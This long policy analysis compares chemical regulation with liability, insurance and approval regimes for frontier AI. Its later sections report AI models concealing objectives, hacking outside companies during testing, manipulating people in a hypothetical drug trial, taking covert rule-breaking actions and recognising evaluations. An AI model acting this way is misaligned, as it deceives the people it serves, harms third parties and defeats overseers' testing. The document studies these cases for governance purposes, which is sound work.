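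The fall in measured chemicals may also overstate the improvement. Agudelo Areiza and colleagues tested 211 American livers collected between 2000 and 2024 for 54 PFAS. The combined level of these PFAS fell by 94%, or by 68% after they adjusted for age, sex and liver health. But a preliminary test of a few livers from the early 2000s found that the 54 substances accounted for less than 10% of the organic fluorine. Some of the rest may come from medicines, and some from PFAS that the study did not test for. Replacement PFAS now make up a larger share of the PFAS detected.

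Phthalate levels have also fallen, and it is just as hard to tell how much the law contributed. *Exposure to Phthalates in European Children, Adolescents and Adults since 2005* reports that a urine marker of the phthalate BBzP fell from 21.8 micrograms per litre in 2005 to 3.9 in 2014–2017 among German children aged three to five. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* (Rodriguez Martin, Gilles and colleagues, 2023) combined European studies from 2000 to 2021 and found that levels of all the restricted phthalates fell in children. The EU banned several of them from toys, temporarily in 1999 and permanently in 2005, and later from cosmetics. REACH authorisation followed in 2015 and a wider restriction in 2020. Levels were already falling when most of these rules came in, and most of the unregulated phthalates in the 2023 paper fell too.

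American levels also fell, although TSCA had not restricted any phthalate. *Temporal Trends in Phthalate Exposures* found that between 2001–2002 and 2009–2010, the marker of BBzP fell by 32% and the marker of DEP, a fragrance ingredient, fell by 42%. A 2008 consumer-products law banned some phthalates from toys, but not DEP. *Time-trends in human urinary concentrations of phthalates and substitutes DEHT and DINCH* found that markers of DEHP, another phthalate, later fell by about 8–15% a year in the United States. None of these studies measured the influence of retailers, who can drop a product long before a regulator acts.

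The European trends are also less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Rodriguez Martin and colleagues gave larger studies more weight by entering their results up to ten times, which makes the trends look less likely to be due to chance than they are. They describe the rise in DINCH, a phthalate substitute, as non-significant in their abstract but report a p-value below 0.0001 for it in their results section.

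For flame retardants, an international treaty did more than either law. PBDEs were the most widely used type until the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants banned them. Many manufacturers switched to organophosphates, only some of which the EU restricts. In European children, one organophosphate marker rose, another fell and two showed no consistent trend. Exposure to organophosphates is now higher than to PBDEs, according to research cited by Rodriguez Martin and colleagues. Some studies have linked organophosphates to behavioural problems in children.

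### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Reducing exposure to a chemical improves health only if its replacement is safer. Replacing a restricted product with one that proves similarly harmful is called regrettable substitution, and till receipts are a well-documented example. Receipts are printed on thermal paper, which contains a developer that makes a dye visible when heated. For years the usual developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which can damage fertility and disrupt hormones.

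France proposed a restriction in 2014, mainly to protect the unborn children of cashiers. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021) puts the cost at about €97 million a year. ECHA's economic committee thought the benefits would probably not justify this cost, especially if manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS). It also noted that cashiers bore the risk, while the cost would be spread thinly across the population. The Commission adopted the restriction in 2016, and it took effect in January 2020.

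Manufacturers did switch developers. The table shows how many tonnes of developer were in thermal paper sold in the EU, according to ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020). Some of the import figures are estimates.

| Developer | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 3,368 | 3,304 | 1,810 |
| BPS | 935 | 1,476 | 2,454 |
| BPA and BPS together | 4,303 | 4,780 | 4,264 |
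| Other developers | 1,460 | 1,943 | 1,963 |

BPA use almost halved in the last year before the ban, but combined use of BPA and BPS in 2019 was only 1% lower than in 2014. ECHA projected that the EU would use 307,000 tonnes of BPS paper a year by 2022, assuming that three-quarters of the remaining BPA paper switched to BPS. In 2014, the EU used 312,000 tonnes of BPA and BPS paper combined.

The benefit therefore depends on how harmful BPS is. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies and found that BPS's hormonal potency was of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. Most of the studies used only cells or other laboratory preparations, so the comparison is less certain for people.

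Suppose that the substitute replaces a share *s* of the restricted chemical and does *r* times as much harm per tonne. The restriction then removes only

*1 − s·r*

of the harm that the withdrawn tonnes would have done. Between 2014 and 2019, BPA use fell by 1,558 tonnes and BPS use rose by 1,519, so *s* was about 0.97. If BPS is as harmful as BPA, the change removed 3% of that harm. If it is half as harmful, the change removed about half. The calculation is rough, because the paper market grew by 12% over the period and some of the extra BPS would have been sold anyway.

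Urine samples show a similar shift. Rodriguez Martin and colleagues found that BPA fell and BPS rose in European women, although food-packaging rules and a French ban also affected BPA over the period.

Switzerland banned BPA and BPS in thermal paper in 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* found that the share of thermal papers containing BPA fell from 82.2% in 2013–2014 to 10.8% in 2021, while the share containing BPS rose from 3.1% to 19.1% despite the ban. Most of the market moved to Pergafast 201, another color developer, which was in 60.3% of papers. Banning BPS, the obvious substitute, kept it from becoming the main replacement, but incomplete enforcement left some on sale.

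### Restricting chemicals in groups

Regulators can respond by restricting similar chemicals as a group, without proving the danger of each one separately. A manufacturer then cannot escape a rule by changing part of a molecule. ECHA and national governments assessed 148 bisphenols and concluded that 34 needed restriction (ECHA, 2022). Germany and Sweden proposed to restrict a set of PFAS that European manufacturers were not known to use, so that companies giving up PFOA could not switch to them. ECHA expected this to cost almost nothing because no factory would have to change.

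Restricting a group of chemicals becomes slower once many companies use it. Germany plans to resubmit its proposal to restrict bisphenols as a group in 2027, according to Leatherbiz's *Germany to resubmit bisphenols restriction dossier in 2027*. That is 13 years after the French proposal on BPA and seven years after ECHA suggested considering a restriction on BPS in receipts. The restriction would cover five bisphenols and some of their salts, in products including thermal paper, according to European Outdoor Group's *REACH Annex XV*. That is far fewer than the 34 bisphenols ECHA identified.

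A group rule may also ban chemicals that do little harm or have no good substitute. The proposed EU restriction on PFAS therefore includes many exemptions, most of them temporary. Its sponsors first assessed 14 sectors and then had to add eight more, according to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*. Grouping reduces the evidence needed on each chemical but increases the work of examining how the chemicals are used.

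To prevent regrettable substitution, *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* proposes that authorities evaluate a substance before issuing its registration number, which would bring REACH closer to approval before release.

### Forecasts of better health

Most figures for the health benefits of chemical laws are forecasts. The Commission has put the benefits of REACH as a whole at up to €50 billion over 25 years. ECHA's more detailed 2021 study covers 33 restrictions that authorities had proposed since 2010, including some that the Commission had not yet adopted. ECHA could put a monetary value on the benefits of only 12 of them, which it estimated at €2.1 billion a year, against costs of about €460 million.

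| Restriction | Cost a year (€ million) | Benefit a year (€ million) | Main assumption behind the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin allergens in textiles and leather | 24 | 708 | It prevents 4,500–18,000 new allergies a year and protects at least 400,000 people who already have one |
| Diisocyanates, used in foams and coatings | 114 | 369 | Training workers prevents over 3,000 of 6,500 new asthma cases a year |
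| Chromium(VI) in leather | 101 | 355 | It prevents 10,800 new allergies a year, and 1.3 million allergic people can wear leather safely |
| Methanol in windscreen fluid | 40 | 323 | It prevents 82 deaths a year, each valued at €3.9 million |
| Four phthalates | 18 | 235 | The phthalates cause some cases of male infertility and genital defects |
| The other seven | 163 | 152 | Varies |
| Total | 460 | 2,142 | |

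Five restrictions account for 93% of the benefits, while the other seven together cost slightly more than their expected benefits. One of those seven, on lead in consumer goods, has benefits equal to its costs only because ECHA assumed it would break even. The benefits of another include the value of waterfowl that lead shot would have poisoned, although ECHA describes the total as health benefits.

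The estimated benefit of the phthalate restriction depends heavily on the assumed link between exposure and disease. ECHA's ranges for infertility and two genital defects add up to a benefit of between €12 million and €556 million a year. At the low end, the restriction costs more than it gains, and at the high end, its benefits are more than thirty times its cost.

The other 21 restrictions cost about €1.3 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the total, and there is no monetary estimate of their benefits to compare with this. The microplastics proposal alone accounts for €955 million, although ECHA used its highest estimate. For restrictions aimed at reducing pollution, ECHA calculated that companies would spend about €12 per kilogram of emissions prevented. But that average covers costs ranging from less than €1 per kilogram for a fertiliser to over €850 for PFOA and related substances.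 A kilogram of a persistent chemical may also do far more damage than a kilogram of fertiliser.

Early action is more valuable when chemicals persist. According to a Commission study described by LexBlog, PFAS pollution could cost Europe at least €440 billion by 2050, and about €330 billion even with a full ban. On these figures, a ban would avoid only about a quarter of the cost, because much of the pollution has already happened.

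### Are the benefits assumed or observed?

Nobody observed these benefits. ECHA's estimates come from documents that authorities wrote to justify restrictions before they took effect. ECHA's committees reviewed the documents, but often had little information on how many people were exposed or how the dose affects the risk. ECHA also left out proposals that its committees had advised against or the Commission had rejected. A forecast may assume that companies comply and choose safe substitutes, and the history of BPA gives reason to doubt both.

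Defenders reply that the estimates also leave out a lot. For skin allergens, ECHA used the low case, which assumes a tenth as many allergies as its main analysis, and it gave no monetary value to the possible effects of BPA on cashiers' children. If regulators had to wait to see fewer cancers, they would repeat the history of asbestos. American courts have been less willing to accept benefits without figures, as in the 1991 asbestos ruling, whereas the European Commission could restrict BPA even though its advisers could not quantify the benefits.

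The forecasts are a reasonable basis for deciding whether to act, but they cannot show that a law worked. Authorities could check many of them, because allergies, asthma and methanol poisoning appear much sooner than cancer and account for 82% of the benefits in ECHA's total. Clinics and poison centres could count cases before and after each restriction, and compare them with cases in countries that did not adopt it.

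### The two laws and lawsuits compared

In the table, a finding is "strong" if official counts or several consistent studies support it, "moderate" if the evidence is narrower or the cause is uncertain, and "weak" if it rests mainly on forecasts or isolated cases.

| | REACH | TSCA | Tort litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies relied heavily on old studies, and ECHA's later orders produced much of the new testing (moderate) | EPA had required tests on only about 200 existing chemicals by 2009, and new chemicals need no standard tests (strong) | Lawsuits rarely led to new research, though the PFOA settlement paid for a study of 69,030 people (moderate) |
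| Data | The public can see study summaries for over 20,000 substances, but many dossiers have gaps (strong) | Companies claimed confidentiality in about 95% of new-chemical notices under the old law (strong) | Lawsuits exposed what asbestos and PFAS makers knew, usually decades late (strong for these cases, weak for others) |
| Innovation | Patents showed no clear overall fall (weak), and listing a substance moved research toward less toxic ones (moderate) | Reviews of new chemicals have been slow since 2016 (strong), but the number of products lost is unknown (weak) | The effect on new chemicals is unknown (no direct evidence) |
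| Harm | Use of some restricted substances fell (moderate), but estimates of better health are mostly forecasts (weak) | EPA restricted few chemicals (strong), and PFOS and PFOA fell after voluntary phase-outs that it supported (moderate) | Liability reduced pollution in some studies (moderate), but its effect on slow diseases is unclear (weak) |

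## How do frontier AI risks fare on the economic criteria?

Shavell's four criteria (knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of being sued and administrative cost) favor different policies for different AI harms. These harms fall roughly into three groups. Ordinary product harm is common and fairly small, and it falls mostly on customers, as when a chatbot invents a refund policy or a coding assistant adds a bug. A large misuse or accident might cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, for instance if criminals used a model to attack thousands of companies at once. A catastrophe, defined here as harm of $1 trillion or more, would exceed what almost any developer could pay, and the worst cases could leave nobody to bring a claim. Experts disagree widely about how likely the larger harms are.

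### Who knows how dangerous a model is?

Developers know far more than officials or judges about how they trained a model and how it behaved in tests. This favours liability, by Shavell's reasoning. For ordinary harm, the market also rewards safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that unreliable chatbots put customers off, so a company that stops its model inventing facts gains business.

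Work on rare disasters brings in no such business, and Trout argues that developers neglect it. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer people chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. A change of wording in one survey is weak evidence for that. A stronger reason to expect neglect is that safety research also helps competitors, who pay nothing for it. Weil argues for liability in *Your AI Breaks It?* but accepts that developers would spend too little on such research even if they expected to pay for all the harm they did.

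Even developers have limited knowledge of the gravest risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline as a result". Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a flaw in the model could affect the work meant to find it.

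In Shavell's model, either the firm or the regulator knows how large the danger is. For these risks neither does, so a regulator would struggle to set a standard and a developer could not tell how much care was enough. The choice of regime then depends on which one makes someone find out how large the danger is. In the solvent example, strict liability led the firm to test only if it expected to pay for a large enough share of the harm. A developer facing a possible catastrophe would expect to pay for very little of the harm.

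### Can developers pay?

In 2025 Trout asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors.

Anthropic is far richer now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its funds on hand at about $131 billion. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June.

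OpenAI looks financially weaker. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It had no debt in June, but its capital spending was only $46 million a quarter (Dina, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, 2026), so creditors would find few buildings or machines to sell. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in its algorithms and staff, and Trout notes that California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a rival.

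The care model from the three-firm example shows what these sums do to incentives. In that model, a firm that faces liability spends

*10 ln(L/100)*,

where *L* is what it expects to lose if an accident happens. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The table gives spending on care, with the expected harm that remains in brackets.

| Harm | Ideal care | Firm can pay $131 billion | Firm can pay $20 billion | Firm can pay $1 billion | Firm can pay $131 billion, but one accident in ten leads to a suit |
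|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 23.0 (10) | 23.0 (10) | 23.0 (10) | 23.0 (10) | 0 (100) |
| $100 billion | 69.1 (10) | 69.1 (10) | 53.0 (50) | 23.0 (1,000) | 46.1 (100) |
| $1 trillion | 92.1 (10) | 71.8 (76) | 53.0 (500) | 23.0 (10,000) | 48.8 (763) |

The model's probability curve is invented, and nobody knows what it would cost to halve the chance of an AI disaster, so only the pattern of the results matters. In the model, a developer as rich as Anthropic has the right incentive to prevent a $100 billion accident if victims always sue. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, it spends about $20 million less on precautions than the ideal, and expected harm is more than seven times as high as it would be at the ideal level. A start-up with $1 billion takes no more care to prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe than to prevent a billion-dollar accident.

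When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its cash, and Trout criticises the simple model for ignoring those profits. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If its owners took the loss of that whole sum into account, the firm would spend 80.1 on care against a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and expected harm would fall to 33.

Victims could still go largely unpaid, because they would share what was left with other creditors. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Suppose it went bankrupt after causing $100 billion of harm and its suppliers claimed a quarter of the promised money. If $131 billion were divided among all claims in proportion to their size, victims would recover about 40% of their losses.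 Most asbestos trusts have paid a smaller share, but Anthropic intends to spend its cash, so less may be left for victims.

Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, because they are racing for a market that they believe will decide the future. Anthropic's filing gives some support to this view, since it says that delaying a model for more tests could harm the company's competitive position, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce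 that duty.

### Would victims sue?

A customer who suffers ordinary harm usually knows whose product was at fault, though the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Other victims may not know that AI played a part. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with a model's help. A victim who suspects AI must still work out which model the thief used and whether its developer or a company that adapted it was at fault.

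If a criminal contributes to the harm, the developer has a defence. American courts generally excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen the crime, but AI companies would find that hard to argue because they have warned about misuse themselves. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 pages to risks, including the use of its models to build weapons (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Even if the crime was foreseeable, the developer may not be liable. Some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as well.

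When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer has no record of who used it or how. Weil thinks courts might hold the developer liable even for harm done with a modified version. But if publishing the weights helped rivals catch up and one of them rushed out a dangerous product, he sees no plausible claim against the original developer.

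National borders are another obstacle to liability. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model and gives patients bad advice. The patients can sue the local company, but nobody knows whether the American developer would be liable too, or under which country's law. Weil adds that a judgment against a foreign developer is worth little if the developer has no assets in the victims' country.

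Large disasters create further problems for liability. Judges sometimes limit it because an award would be enormous, and harms such as election interference may give no individual a right to sue. In the extreme case, Weil says, nobody would survive to bring a claim, or no court would be working to hear it.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases the company made public between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, without trying to conceal what they did. Meta confirmed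 a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These cases are unusually easy to attribute because the developers were running the models themselves, examined what had happened and admitted it. Criminals who use a model have no reason to do the same. There may be other incidents that the public doesn't know about, since it learned of most of these from the companies involved, although British government testers reported a separate one.

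Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical case two years earlier. They thought a developer could be liable for careless containment if a computer worm that researchers had asked a model to write escaped the test environment and damaged millions of machines. Negligence law handles configuration errors well, because a plaintiff would have to show that the company set up the test badly, not that building the model was unreasonable. Injury law also applies during testing, which a rule about releases might not cover.

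The weak point of a claim would be its size. If an intruder damages nothing, the victim may have lost only the cost of investigating, and negligence law may not cover that kind of economic loss. The developer could therefore pay almost nothing in court, even when the incident is an alarming sign of what its model might do.

### What would each regime cost to run?

Liability has the same cost advantage for ordinary AI harm as in Shavell's restaurant example, because businesses use models in too many ways for any agency to check them all.

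The argument is much weaker for the largest risks, because only a few companies build frontier models. Suppose supervising ten developers costs $20 million each a year, or $200 million in all. To be worth the money, supervision would have to cut the annual probability of a $1 billion accident by 20 percentage points. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a cut of 0.02 percentage points would be enough.

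A shortage of qualified staff may constrain a regulator more than a shortage of money, because AI companies hire from the same small pool of people who can judge a frontier model. EPA has had similar trouble finding scientists to review chemicals, which are much better understood than frontier models. Courts need experts too, but only when a case arises.

### The case for liability

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025), an article on the website of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, argues that a regulator needs some view of how much risk is acceptable before it can approve or reject a model, but experts disagree widely about how much risk there is. A court does not have to settle that question because it deals with an injury that has already happened. Weil also argues that developers have little reason to keep improving safety after approval, whereas liability lasts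 as long as the product does. Liability most benefits people who are not customers, because they cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer product.

Weil thinks a negligence rule would not achieve this because courts seldom ask whether an activity was worth its risks. In an AI case, the court would probably ask whether the developer had used the industry's usual safety methods. If those methods are inadequate, a developer could follow them all, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, as the law already does to people who use explosives or keep tigers. He expects this to slow innovation only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits.

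That last claim holds only if developers capture most of the benefits. A model that speeds up medical research may well have the large spillover that, in Henry and colleagues' model, makes full liability too discouraging. There is also a legal obstacle, since courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. They regard injury law as a useful supplement to regulation but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

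### Damages for near misses

Strict liability alone does nothing about harm too large for a developer to pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. He imagines a company that asks an AI system to run a drug trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The company can pay for these injuries, but the incident shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might wait until it could do far worse. Weil would have the court charge the responsible company for that risk as well as for the injuries.

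Suppose that a flaw in a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $5 million of harm, and that for every 1,000 such accidents there is one catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The annual chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 100,000, and expected harm is about $10 million a year, nearly all of it from the catastrophe. A developer that can pay at most $131 billion expects to pay only $1.4 million a year under strict liability. If fixing the flaw costs $5 million a year, the developer won't fix it, even though the fix would prevent about twice its cost in expected harm.

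Under Weil's rule, courts would divide the $869 billion that the developer could not pay after a catastrophe among the 1,000 near misses. Each near miss would then cost the developer $869 million in punitive damages. This would raise the developer's expected cost to about $10 million a year, so the developer would pay for the fix.

The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. If there were only ten for each catastrophe, each near miss would have to cost the company responsible about $87 billion. Anthropic could pay that today, but a company with $20 billion could not. Nobody knows the ratio. The 2026 incidents show that warnings do occur, but nobody can estimate the ratio from them without a catastrophe to compare them with. Weil says that if warnings are rare, governments may have to fall back on approval before release.

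The court would also have to decide whether an accident was a sign of a larger danger or an ordinary fault. This is difficult, but the court could study a real failure and the developer's records, which is more evidence than a regulator has when predicting how a new model will behave.

Valuing the danger is harder still. If one expert estimates that such accidents become catastrophes one time in 100 and another estimates one in 10,000, the damages in the example could be $8.7 billion or $87 million. Regulators need similar estimates to decide what to approve, so this is not a reason to prefer regulation. But it undercuts Weil's claim that liability can work without agreement about risk. That claim holds when courts measure injuries that have happened, but damages for near misses depend on a forecast.

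A third difficulty is that American constitutional law limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times compensatory damages. The ratio in the example is 174 to 1. If a court stopped at nine times, each near miss would add only $45 million, and the developer, facing an expected cost of $1.8 million a year, still would not fix the flaw. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also bars juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people who are not part of the case. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which must be the company's rather than the model's.

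The Constitution sometimes permits punitive damages far above the actual loss. The Supreme Court upheld an award of 526 times the loss in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), taking into account the harm the defendant's scheme might have done, and *State Farm* allows higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes little loss. Neither exception fits a careful developer well. A legislature could instead impose a fine payable to the state, which would be unconstitutional only if it were grossly disproportionate to the offence. But the government would then be running a penalty system and might not need a victim's lawsuit.

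Heavy damages for near misses would also give developers a reason to keep quiet about them, much as Shapira and Zingales feared for polluters. Anthropic would have faced a different decision about its voluntary disclosures if each one had made it liable for $869 million. Courts could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, but a discount large enough to encourage reporting would also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents.

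### Could insurers act as regulators?

An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But companies with insurance have less to lose from an accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, studies when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

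Trout's best example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which specialises in that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and sets premiums partly according to what its inspectors find. Nobody does the same for catastrophic AI risks. Trout expects existing policies to cover most ordinary AI harms, although insurers have begun to write exclusions. But policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, acts resembling war and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer will pay for each claim. Any insurer willing to cover an AI catastrophe would probably charge more than 10% of the sum insured each year, compared with at most 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost over $2 billion a year.

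Even if every developer had such cover, its effect would depend on the developer's size. In the care model, suppose that the insurer makes its customer take the care that would be right if the two were one firm. Adding $20 billion of cover to a start-up with $1 billion raises its care from 23.0 to 53.5, which cuts expected harm from a $100 billion accident from 1,000 to 48. Adding the same cover to a company with $131 billion raises its care only from 71.8 to 73.2. This fits Trout's view that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the richest developers. He thinks it could still help them by holding all competitors to the same minimum standards, so that no company gains an advantage by neglecting safety.

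Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price known dangers, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well even with little data. Dangers that nobody had considered, such as an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, led many insurers to withdraw cover. Trout adds that governments had not foreseen that attack either.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow rule that would make a few major developers insure against catastrophes. Ideally, one insurer owned jointly by the developers would cover them all, because it would know the industry well and keep the benefits of any safety research it paid for. The rule would stop developers from meeting the requirement through insurers they own individually. He argues that a broad rule requiring perhaps $100 million of cover from many firms would mostly produce cheap policies full of exclusions.

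Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping its standards low, because courts judge care largely by industry practice. Trout suggests strict liability instead, which would make the insurer pay even when its customers had followed normal practice.

Insurance would still not cover the largest risks. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to pay for hurricanes, fires and car accidents. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. Setting that charge, like setting a private premium, would require measuring how dangerous each model is.

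## Could approval of AI models work in practice?

Approval, like damages for near misses and insurance premiums, depends on measuring how dangerous a model is, and the regulator would need that measurement before release. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let drug regulators do this: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure the risk, testing and development that outsiders can observe, and an industry small enough to supervise. In 2024 they thought frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions but could later.

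### What would the regulator approve?

A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so reports from thousands of patients are all evidence about one product. An AI model keeps changing as its developer updates it, customers fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, and software companies connect it to tools that let it act on its own. Any of these changes can alter the risk. A regulator could not keep up if it had to approve every change, but if it approved only the original model, a firm could submit a cautious version and loosen it afterwards.

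On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of cybersecurity partners. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong filters that block requests for help with computer attacks, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Most of the difference in risk comes from the filters and from who has access, so a regulator would have to approve the model together with its safeguards and its intended users.

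If a developer publishes a model's weights, no agency can recall the copies or keep the safeguards in place. Approval would then be a single, irreversible decision about the model without its safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model.

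Requiring approval only at release would also miss risks that arise earlier. A drug that fails in trials does little harm on the shelf, but an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals its weights or if it breaks out of a test, as several did in 2026. Developers also use new models in their own research before releasing them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin with a large training run, or with the operation of the data centre that stores the model. American drug law offers a precedent, since it requires every drug under study to be authorised as an investigational drug. But moving the veto back to training would give officials control over research as well as products.

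### Whom would the regulator watch?

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition about firms. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, and they are easy to identify. Below the frontier the condition is less well met, because training methods keep getting cheaper and small companies can make significant changes to other people's models. Companies that build products on a model also make choices that affect its risk, but they often lack the information to test the model. Drug regulators can rely on doctors, who control prescriptions, and on insurers, who pay only for recognised treatments, but AI has no equivalents yet.

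Outsiders can see drug trials because companies must register the molecule and recruit hospitals and statisticians. An AI developer can run its tests on its own computers without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners and see hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. Even drug regulators struggle to oversee firms after approval. By 2013, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

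Training is harder to hide than testing because it takes so much computing power, money and electricity that the companies renting out the computers would probably notice. Governments also have more access to the models than they did in 2024. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But such agreements cover only the firms that sign them, and an American approval law would do little to control a model trained abroad whose weights anyone can download.

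Some developers might move to countries with looser rules, but the history of medicines gives some reason to doubt that standards would fall everywhere as a result. Europe long had weaker drug approval than the United States, and it moved towards the stricter American system.

### What would play the part of a toxicity test?

The closest equivalent to a toxicity test is a capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Both give results that a regulator can compare across products. In other evaluations, testers put a model in a staged situation to see whether it deceives people or breaks rules, or experts try to get past its safeguards, which developers call red-teaming.

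Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, but AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell regard this as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval. Red-teamers mostly test for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

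Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 test conversations without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day could therefore still fail about 30,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are wrong answers about train times, but even one might be too many if it helps someone make a biological weapon.

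These calculations also assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests, and research since 2025 gives reason to doubt this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of a model carrying out a task than on chats.

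AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the trained models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the experimenters made a model more aware of being tested, and more common when they made it less aware, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models distinguish tests from real use more often than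 before and that test results before release do not reliably predict risk afterwards.

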